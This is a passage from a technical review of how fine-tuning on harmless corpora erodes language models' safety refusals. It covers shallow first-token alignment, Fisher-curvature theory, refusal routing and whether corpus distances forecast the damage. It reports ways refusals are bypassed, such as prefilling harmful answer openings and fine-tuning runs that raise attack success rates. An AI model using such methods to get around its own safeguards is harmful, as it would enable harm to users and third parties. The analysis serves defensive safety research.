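where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the new data and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the learner's version of it. The first term falls as $\beta$ falls, so training drives the old behavior to zero however well the learner had mastered it. Overlapping behaviors end the same way. Reinforcement learning toward a target that includes the old behavior reverses the KL divergence, and then the old behavior survives. The pull that could distort it shrinks exponentially as the two behaviors move further apart.

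This model overstates forgetting under supervised fine-tuning because it leaves out prompts. A real language model can answer medical questions one way and harmful requests another, so learning to answer the first need not take probability away from its existing responses to the second. Most of the experiments on harmless data also did not find total collapse. The model still shows that nothing inherent in supervised fine-tuning prevents it.

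### Safety loss as a KL divergence

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, compare the fine-tuned model with the aligned model instead of comparing two corpora. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the ideal distribution of answers to a safety prompt $x$. They score a model by the average log-probability it gives to ideal answers, so the loss from fine-tuning is

$$\Delta u = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_M(y\mid x)}{\pi_{M'}(y\mid x)}.$$

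Now assume that the aligned model was already optimal, meaning that $\pi_M = q$ on every safety prompt. Replacing $q$ with $\pi_M$ gives

$$\Delta u = \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{M'}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

This is an equality, so unlike the upper bounds it would rank corpora perfectly by this measure of loss. But it requires the answers of $M'$ to safety prompts, which do not exist before training. It does not include the distance between the corpus and the alignment data, and the corpus matters only through its effect on $M'$.

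The optimality assumption is also strong. KL divergence is never negative, so under this assumption fine-tuning can never improve safety. In several of the experiments on refusal, it did. Without the assumption, the same algebra gives a difference of two divergences,

$$\Delta u = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{M'}) - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_M)\right],$$

which is negative if training moves the model closer to the ideal. Springer and colleagues call their assumption idealized and show that their later results, which attribute the loss to curvature, need only a weaker one. The identity itself needs the full assumption.

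Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of safety. When Paramkusham's fine-tuned Llama switched from straight to curly apostrophes in its refusals, its answers diverged from the original model's, but it still refused.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, prove that even careful measurements of the starting model are not enough, in general, to calculate the final divergence. Two training processes can behave identically near the starting weights, matching in every derivative measured, and still differ by any chosen amount in how likely they are to cause a given kind of forgetting.

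The problem also arose in their experiments. They nudged a model's weights, measured how this changed its preference for the right answer to each of 64 facts, and used the measurements to predict the effects of other small nudges. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.97 at their standard learning rate. Yet five predictions of forgetting based on the same method failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the method on.

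They had more success with the modest goal of certifying that particular facts will probably survive. Their full bound certifies a fact only if the model's response to nudges changes little during training relative to the fact's margin of safety. It held in all 112 conditions, while a simplified version that ignores such changes failed in 14. However, the bound doesn't cover refusals, and it requires one complete training run on the new data before it can be applied to further runs with the examples in a different order.

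### Two corpora at the same distance

Even perfect knowledge of a distance can leave out what matters most. Suppose every answer in the alignment data and in two corpora either declines, complies or hedges, in these invented shares:

| Answer | Alignment data $A$ | Corpus $X$ | Corpus $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Complies | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hedges | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

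The total variation between $A$ and $X$ is $\tfrac12(0.4+0.4+0) = 0.4$. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(A\,\|\,X) = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.2} \approx 0.44.$$

Both numbers are the same for $Y$, because $Y$ is $X$ with complying and hedging swapped. The best classifier given only the type of answer is wrong 30% of the time for either corpus, which gives a proxy A-distance of 0.8 for both. MMD is also equal if the kernel treats the three types as equally different.

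But training on $X$ increases compliance, while training on $Y$ increases hedging. Suppose the aligned model answers a set of harmful prompts in the proportions of $A$, and training moves those proportions halfway toward the corpus's. After training on $X$, the model complies with 40% of the prompts instead of 20%. After training on $Y$, it still complies with 20% and hedges more. If a judge counts only compliance as unsafe, training on $X$ raises ASR by 20 points and training on $Y$ leaves it unchanged.

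Computing the divergence in Springer and colleagues' identity from the trained models would not separate the two corpora either, because the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one is about 0.10 in both cases. Compliance differs because ASR depends on which answers gained probability, while these measures capture only how much probability moved.

Wasserstein distance can distinguish the corpora only if a researcher first labels the answers and decides that complying is further from declining than hedging is. If declining is placed at 0, hedging at 1 and complying at 2, then $X$ is at a distance of 0.8 from $A$ and $Y$ is at 0.4. A distance based on the vocabulary of radiology reports would include neither the labels nor the ordering.

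## Why can a corpus unrelated to safety weaken refusal?

A language model uses the same weights to answer a medical question and to refuse a harmful request, so training on one can affect the other. It is harder to explain why refusal often suffers much more than other abilities. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science questions and another on 256 safety examples, then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The science-trained copy's accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. The safety-trained copy had refused every harmful test prompt before fine-tuning, but answered 85.7% of them afterwards.

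Researchers have proposed several explanations. They are partly compatible, but each suggests something different to measure before training.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that alignment training mainly changes how a model's answers begin. They gave Llama-2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no alignment training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so alignment training can make a model look safe by changing only its first few words.

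In the reverse test, the researchers started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and the model went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time. The KL divergence between the chat model and the pretrained model was also much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones.

A simple calculation shows why such a refusal is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is

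$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose alignment has lowered the first factor to 0.01 and left the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.009. If fine-tuning raises the first factor to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.45, although the model's behavior after the first token is the same as before.

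Harmless data could raise that first factor by accident. A chat model usually opens a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a specialization corpus often start with the content itself. The model gives these openings a low probability, so the first tokens produce a large loss and large gradients. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the resulting updates change how the model opens all its answers, including refusals.

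Ten steps of training on harmless data raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% with SAMSum (summaries of conversations) and to 13.6% with SQL Create Context (questions to turn into database queries). After more than 600 steps, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps.

The researchers then penalized changes to the model's output probabilities, most heavily for the first five tokens. They also tried a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2 7B Chat after training.

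| Corpus | Ordinary training (%) | Warm-up only (%) | Penalty only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Warm-up alone removed most of the loss without making the model worse at its new tasks. The penalty alone worked for SQL but did nothing for SAMSum. Qi and colleagues credit the penalty with most of the improvement, which is true of their tests on deliberately harmful data but not of these harmless corpora. The results are good evidence that a few large early steps can cause most of the damage, but weaker evidence that the opening tokens are responsible, because a warm-up slows learning on every token.

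A model that opens its refusals with a fixed phrase also won't necessarily lose them after training. Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I am unable", yet its attack success rate (ASR) rose by only about a percentage point after training on any of the three corpora, though its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

A more direct test is whether deeper refusal better survives fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After standard fine-tuning on SAMSum, the model's ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without this safety training. On SQL, it was 3.8%, compared with 15.4%. Some of this benefit may come from additional refusal training, since half of the safety training used ordinary refusals with no harmful opening.

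Two later papers explain why alignment training tends to be shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens produce small gradients. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradients from more terms of the loss. It presents this as a limitation of token-by-token training, whatever the alignment method.

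Newer training designs suggest that shallow refusal is avoidable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and they diverge strongly from the base model throughout their answers to safety prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. Its divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. A forecast that assumes shallow refusal might therefore fail for these models, even if it works for older chat models.

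### Sensitive directions in the weights

Two updates of the same size can affect refusal very differently if refusal depends on some combinations of weights much more than others. Fisher information measures this dependence. For a model with weights $\theta^*$, safety prompts $x$ and answers $y$ sampled from the model, it is the matrix

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)^\top\right].$$

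If $v$ is a unit vector, then $v^\top F v$ is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the answers change as the weights move along $v$. The model's answers to safety prompts are most sensitive to weight changes along the eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues.

Springer and colleagues equate safety loss with the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models on safety prompts. That divergence is zero before training and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its slope is zero. For a small change in weights $\Delta\theta$, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

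$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Suppose a model has only two directions, one with an eigenvalue of 100 and the other with an eigenvalue of 0.01. An update of length 0.1 along the first direction causes a loss of $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. An update of the same length along the second causes a loss of $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00005$, which is 10,000 times smaller. If the second update also moves by just 0.01 along the first direction, its loss rises to about 0.005, a hundredfold increase.

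Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal, so its updates can't be random with respect to the directions in weight space to which refusal is sensitive. In a model with $n$ weights and $d$ sensitive directions, a random update has on average only $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions, or one part in ten million for a hundred directions and a billion weights. The corpus may push the weights along these directions from the first step, but Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious explanation.

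### How training can bend toward sensitive directions

Their theory applies to a model and a corpus that meet three conditions:

1. A small number of directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of the safety behavior.
2. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is almost orthogonal (at right angles) to those directions at the start of training.
3. As training proceeds, the gradient turns toward them.

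Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $\nabla g$ the matrix of its derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, the weights have changed by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3).$$

Under the second condition, the first term barely moves the model in the sensitive directions. The second term can, because it is the rate at which the path bends. Its strength is

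$$\gamma = \left\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\right\|,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part in the sensitive directions and $F^{1/2}$ gives more weight to the more sensitive ones. Movement in those directions then grows as $t^2$. The safety loss is quadratic in that movement, so it should grow at least as

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

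Fine-tuning can start to change a weight that refusal depends on, even if it has no effect on that weight at first. Suppose refusal depends on weight $b$ but not on weight $a$, both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a-ab$. At the start, changing $b$ doesn't affect the loss, so training increases only $a$. Once $a$ is positive, increasing $b$ also lowers the loss, so training increases $b$ too. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$. If the safety loss is $50b^2$, it grows 16-fold between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.2$, from about 0.00125 to about 0.02.

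A loss that grows as $t^4$ starts slowly, though Springer and colleagues use the fourth power to explain why safety can collapse suddenly. If training on a corpus moves the weights along the sensitive directions from the first step, the loss grows as $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. Qi and colleagues found most of the damage within ten steps, when the gradients were largest, which may fit this simpler case better.

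The theorem also assumes that training follows the gradient continuously, whereas real training takes finite steps and often uses an optimizer such as AdamW that rescales the gradient for each weight. It further assumes that the losses are smooth, that the sensitive directions stay fixed or rotate slowly, and that the quadratic formula is at least a lower bound on the safety loss. Even under these assumptions, the result covers only an early period of training, whose length the theorem does not specify.

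The proof also has a gap. Its quadratic formula for safety loss has an error that can be as large as a constant times $t^3$, and the proof subtracts this error from a term that grows as $t^4$. For small $t$, the error can be larger than that term (at $t=0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$), so the lower bound could be negative and guarantee nothing. My example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. A tighter estimate of the error might repair the proof, but the paper doesn't provide one.

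### What the curvature experiments tested

The experiments in the paper never measure $\gamma$ or check whether the loss grows as $t^4$. They test two other claims.

One claim is that only a few directions are sensitive. Springer and colleagues estimated the matrix $F$ from the gradients of 100 safe answers, each compressed to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, no matter how many directions are sensitive, so only the steep decline within those 100 is evidence for the claim.

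The other claim is that overlap with the sensitive directions predicts damage. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored each run by $\Delta W^\top F\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the compressed change in weights. They say the score needs only the dataset and a precomputed $F$, but $\Delta W$ doesn't exist until training has finished. A developer could therefore use the score to avoid running a safety test, but would still have to train the model first.

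The study compared the score with a judge model's harmfulness ratings of the answers, from 1 to 5. In full fine-tuning, the score distinguished deliberately bad financial and medical advice from ordinary datasets, but it did not distinguish 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier study had selected as especially damaging. These examples are the most relevant case for ordinary specialization because their text is harmless, yet training on them raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to the damage.

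In the paper's own results, the Llama model's harmfulness score fell marginally, to 1.10, after LoRA training on either SAMSum or GSM8K. The paper nevertheless states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, and concludes that degradation is unavoidable.

### A refusal signal that no longer controls the answer

Guo and colleagues also use Fisher information, but they look for the damage in particular layers. In their account, a model learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, and alignment training then connects that recognition to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection, which they call output routing, but leaves the recognition in place.

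The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions, so refusal depends more heavily on a few directions. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue in each layer, was then compared before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. For refusals, it fell in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in one weight matrix of the final layer. For science questions, it rose by a factor of only 1.2 in that matrix.

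The 11.2-fold rise may be partly a symptom of lost refusals. Guo and colleagues computed these values from a fixed set of refusals, not from each model's own answers. Training on a refusal produces a small gradient when the model already gives that refusal nearly all its probability. Once the model has stopped refusing, the gradient is usually larger, and so is the measured sharpness. But this wouldn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers.

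The next experiment looked at the model's internal activations. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers converted the activation just before the first word of the answer into scores for possible next tokens. They then computed the margin

$$m_\ell = \max_{r\,\in\,\text{refusal tokens}} z_\ell(r) \;-\; \max_{c\,\in\,\text{compliance tokens}} z_\ell(c),$$

where $z_\ell$ is the score at that layer. In the aligned model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The refusal signal had therefore survived without controlling the answer.

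To test cause and effect, researchers copied the activation at one layer of the aligned model into the fine-tuned model as it read the same prompt. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and the reverse swap made the aligned model's margin negative. The final-layer copy was bound to restore nearly all of the margin, wherever the damage began, because almost no computation remains between that layer and the choice of a word. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying those activations had less effect because the fine-tuned model's later layers partly undid the refusal.

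Guo and colleagues also found that refusal was easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought ASR back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one trained with about 10,000.

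The effect of the opening phrase is weak evidence that anything survived from alignment training, because Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in a pretrained model that had never been aligned. The quick retraining is better evidence, but it would be more convincing if compared with the number of examples a never-aligned model needs to learn to refuse.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the idea that a model can recognize harmful content without refusing to produce it. The researchers interrupted harmful answers by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless content using the activations at those markers, and it was more accurate when the markers came later in the answer. A model's activations can therefore strongly indicate that its answer is harmful while it continues to write it.

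### Are there separate safety directions?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no set of directions specific to refusal in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*). If such a set existed, a developer could measure how far a corpus pushes a model along those directions, or block that movement during training.

Researchers compared the weights of each aligned model with those of its pretrained version to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models separately on math problems and on harmful answers. Both updates had about the same share of their squared length in the alignment directions. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of its effect, on both math ability and harmfulness, than keeping an equally large random part. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

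In another test, the researchers trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but math accuracy fell faster. They also measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates. The math and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than with the alignment update, which the harmful training was supposed to reverse.

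These results count against any method that uses the largest weight changes from alignment to locate safety in the weights. They count less against the Fisher account, because refusal isn't necessarily sensitive to changes in the directions in which the weights moved most. Springer and colleagues' formula also doesn't require the sensitive directions to affect only safety. It would still hold if the same directions mattered for mathematics, though protecting them would then tend to interfere with learning mathematics.

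Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that those from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from math prompts. But they used the activation at the last generated token, and *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the signal of harm was far weaker in generated tokens than at the inserted markers. Their overlap measure also compares the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a single weak direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

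Asif and Amiri's protected model learned medicine and kept most of its refusals, so in practice learning a domain can be partly separated from losing refusals. It is still unclear whether anyone can find the right directions from the weights alone.

### What each mechanism lets a forecaster measure

If shallow refusal is the cause, a forecaster can run the aligned model over the corpus and record its loss and gradients on the first few tokens of each answer. Large values would mean large updates early in training. But large values can't be sufficient for damage, because the multiple-choice datasets that Eiras and colleagues used did not weaken refusal, even though a bare answer letter is presumably an unusual opening for a chat model. The forecast also has to include the learning-rate schedule, since a warm-up can prevent most of the damage from the same corpus.

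The Fisher account gives a formula for the first training step. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the average gradient of the corpus is $g$, the predicted safety loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g^\top F g \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^\top g\right)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answer to safety prompt $i$. The sum needs only $N$ inner products, so nobody has to store the enormous matrix $F$. However, squaring removes the sign. A corpus that makes refusals more likely gets the same score as one that makes them less likely by the same amount.

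The curvature account adds $\gamma$. Springer and colleagues recommend that developers estimate it before training, but they also call the calculation of second derivatives prohibitively expensive. It may be cheaper than they suggest, because $\nabla g\,g$ is only the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. A forecaster could approximate it by computing the gradient twice, a tiny distance apart:

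$$\nabla g\,g \approx \frac{g(\theta^*+hg)-g(\theta^*)}{h}.$$

The experiments give no indication of whether $\gamma$ would forecast damage.

If output routing is the weak point, the aligned model's refusal margin on each harmful prompt is useful for prediction. Refusals should fail first on prompts with small margins. But the margin is the same whichever corpus comes next, so it can help compare models but not corpora. To rank corpora, a forecaster would have to estimate how far and in which direction training on each one would move the margin.

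## Do distances between corpora forecast the damage?

Getting gradients or refusal margins requires running the aligned model on safety prompts. Computing a distance between two corpora takes much less work, and a hospital could do it for every candidate corpus before choosing one. However, there is little evidence that such a distance forecasts loss of refusal. Only two studies come close to testing this, and neither measures the distance from several harmless corpora to one model's alignment data.

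### From two corpora to one number

An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and similar texts should have similar embeddings. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) used a chat model's last-layer activation at the final token of each answer as the embedding. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

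The simplest way to compare whole corpora is to average the similarity over all pairs. If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the embeddings of the alignment data and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ those of the specialization corpus, all of length 1, the average is

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\langle a_i, b_j\rangle = \langle \bar a, \bar b\rangle,$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average embeddings. The spread of each corpus drops out, and this can produce absurd results. Suppose half the alignment examples point north and half point east. Corpus X has exactly the same embeddings, while every example in corpus Y points northeast. The average similarity to the alignment data is 0.5 for X and 0.71 for Y, so Y counts as closer even though X is identical to the alignment data.

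A transport distance avoids this problem because it matches individual texts. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) defines the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings from the frozen aligned model. In the example, the transport distance is 0 for X and 0.29 for Y. The paper uses the transport distance to choose training examples, not to forecast damage. It favors examples that bring the corpus closer to a few dozen trusted examples of the same task and further from a collection of harmful text.

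The result also depends on which layers are used and whether the corpora are compared through embeddings. Zhang and colleagues average their similarity scores over every layer of the model, partly because the most informative layer differs between models. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that doesn't use embeddings, the KL divergence between the token frequencies of a corpus and those of pretraining data.

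A researcher must also decide what to measure the distance from. The alignment data is the natural choice, but developers of released models seldom publish it. Hsiung and colleagues aligned their own models, so they had the alignment data.

### Alignment data that resembles the later corpus

Hsiung and colleagues expected safety training to be more fragile when it used a narrow range of examples similar to the corpus used for later fine-tuning. To test this, they trained base versions of two Llama-2 and two Gemma-2 models on 52,000 general conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails with answers from Llama-2 7B Chat. They ranked the 7,774 safety examples by average similarity to each fine-tuning corpus, then aligned separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar and a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 each time. Finally,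 they fine-tuned each model on its corpus, which in the harmless cases was either Alpaca or SAMSum.

The table shows the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between models aligned on the most similar and the least similar examples. A positive gap means the most similar examples gave the less safe model.

| Model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning (points) | Gap after Alpaca (points) | Gap after SAMSum (points) |
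|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

All 16 gaps after fine-tuning are positive, which would be very unlikely if similarity made no difference, but most of the individual gaps are weak evidence. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a point, which fits a test of 300 prompts. At an ASR near 42%, sampling error alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 4 points, and variation between training seeds would add to that.

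The paper's headline figure is a reduction in harmfulness of up to 10.33 points. For Llama-2 7B, the main model, a gap of that size appeared on Alpaca only when the researchers mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data as a defense (27.7% compared with 17.3%). Without a defense, this model's gaps were between 3 and 7.3 points, but the 13B model's gap on SAMSum was 10.3 points.

A larger problem for forecasting is that, for three of the four models, the similar examples had already produced a less safe model before fine-tuning began. A forecast of $\Delta_B$, the change in safety, should exclude that initial difference. Subtracting it reduces the average gap from 6.6 points to about 2.2, and only 10 of the 16 gaps remain positive. The subtraction is approximate because the starting scores are averages over models prepared for four different later datasets. Still, it suggests that models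 aligned on similar data were often less safe from the start, rather than losing safety faster during specialization.

The results also don't follow a smooth trend. If similarity drove the damage, models aligned on random examples should fall between the other two groups in safety. They did in all eight comparisons on SAMSum, but on Alpaca they were the least safe of the three groups in five of the eight.

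Developers also shouldn't discard alignment examples just because they resemble the later corpus. In seven of eight comparisons, models aligned on all 7,774 examples were safer after specialization than models aligned on only the 5,000 least similar to that corpus.

Most importantly, Hsiung and colleagues varied the alignment data, not the specialization corpus. A hospital that has already chosen a model can't change the model's alignment data. It needs to know which of its own corpora will do more damage. The only results here relevant to that question come from the models aligned on all the examples, each of which was fine-tuned on both harmless corpora.

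| Model | ASR after Alpaca (%) | ASR after SAMSum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 63.0 | 52.3 |

Alpaca did more damage than SAMSum to two of the four models and less to the other two. The alignment data was the same throughout, so a distance computed from the texts alone would rank the two corpora the same way for every model and be wrong for half of them. A distance based on each model's own embeddings could change the ranking, but the paper doesn't report whether it does.

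### Six corpora and thirteen features

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) varied the specialization corpus. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six question-and-answer datasets, two of them openly harmful, and compared 13 features of each dataset with the trained model's attack success rate under three automated attacks, which search for wording that makes a model comply.

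| Corpus | ASR under attack, average (%) | ASR on plain harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| Alpaca | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Law | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5 | 57.0 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7 | 62.3 |

The rank correlation with ASR was −0.41 for KL divergence (p = 0.09) and 0.04 for cosine similarity. The toxicity of the questions and of the answers correlated much more strongly with ASR, at about 0.7 each.

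These figures don't test whether distance from the alignment data matters, because Pandey and colleagues measured the distance between each question and its own answer. A corpus with low divergence has answers that stay close to their questions, but it could still be near to or far from the model's alignment data. The paper also applies the KL divergence formula to embeddings without explaining how it turns them into probabilities, so it is unclear what the result measures.

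The two harmful corpora make the correlation negative because their average divergences were only 8.4 and 7.0, compared with 14.9 for Alpaca and 12.2 for engineering. The legal corpus had an even lower divergence, 5.0, but barely changed the model. Toxicity similarly correlates with ASR because it distinguishes the openly harmful corpora from the others. It could hardly rank Alpaca, engineering and law, which all had average toxicity below 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

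The p-values are also too small. They match a calculation with 18 data points, which is what six corpora and three attacks would give. But each corpus has only one value for each feature, so there are only six independent points. With six points, a correlation of −0.41 has a p-value of about 0.4, and even a correlation of 0.7 isn't statistically significant.

The four harmless corpora caused almost no damage, so there was little to predict among them. The largest rise under any one attack was 5 points, or about four of 80 prompts. On 400 plain harmful requests, the largest rise was three prompts. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by at most half a point. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once the training loss reached a fixed value, so the training may have been too light to do much harm.

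### A larger test of ordinary forgetting

The largest test of whether similarity predicts forgetting comes from outside safety research. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with public pretraining data, on 85 tasks, one at a time. After each task, they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting each document in a large sample of its pretraining data. They then compared this forgetting with four measures of similarity between the task and the document.

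| Similarity between task and document | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.05 |
| Embeddings | 0.02 |
| Gradients of both | 0.06 |
| Document gradient and actual weight change | −0.003 |

All four are close to zero, although the last one even uses the weights of the trained model.

The forgetting was not random, however. Let $z_{ij}$ be the forgetting of document $j$ after the model learns task $i$. In the OLMo models, a simple product,

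$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j,$$

explained more than half of the variation, where $\alpha_i$ depends only on the task and $\beta_j$ only on the document. If all the $\beta_j$ are positive, a task that causes more forgetting of one document also causes more forgetting of every other. Some tasks are destructive and some documents are fragile, but it doesn't matter whether a task and a document are alike. Adding two more products of the same kind explained about 69% of the variation, so the pairing of task and document does have some effect. Jin and Ren found, for example, that a larger OLMo model forgot Stack Overflow pages less when it learned summarization and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. The similarity measures simply failed to capture such patterns.

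This result shows that embedding similarity can't be assumed to forecast forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a distance that forecasts damage to refusals. Forgetting of a single document is noisier than an average over hundreds of safety prompts, and refusals differ from web pages. A task could also do more damage because it lies close to the pretraining data as a whole, which a comparison of individual pairs might miss. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied a different kind of learning, also found no significant independent effect of task similarity; the effect seemed to depend on how complex the tasks were.

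### Near or far?

To forecast damage from the distance between two corpora, a forecaster needs to know whether greater distance means more damage or less. Shi and Wang's bound on forgetting grows with the distance between old and new data, which suggests that more distant corpora are riskier. Hsiung and colleagues argue that more similar data is riskier. Springer and colleagues derive the same prediction from a simple model in which unrelated updates miss the weights that refusal depends on, so only similar data does harm. But they reject that prediction, concluding from earlier experiments that damage is "task-dependent (not similarity based)".

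Research on smaller networks also leaves open whether greater distance between tasks increases or reduces forgetting. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that similar tasks caused less forgetting in one setting and more in another. The paper's explanation is that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, which Goldfarb and colleagues also found in linear models. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) proves that with two tasks, forgetting increases as their ideal solutions move apart, but in a sequence of four tasks, making two of them less alike can reduce it.

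A peak in the middle could explain why researchers disagree, but it wouldn't help a forecaster much. In the small linear example with forgetting $c(1-c)$, raising the similarity $c$ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases forgetting from 0.16 to 0.24, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces it from 0.24 to 0.16. A hospital that knows only that one corpus is closer than another can't tell whether the closer one would cause more forgetting or less. It would also have to know where the peak lies for its own model and embeddings.

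Part of the conflict may come from measuring distance from different things.

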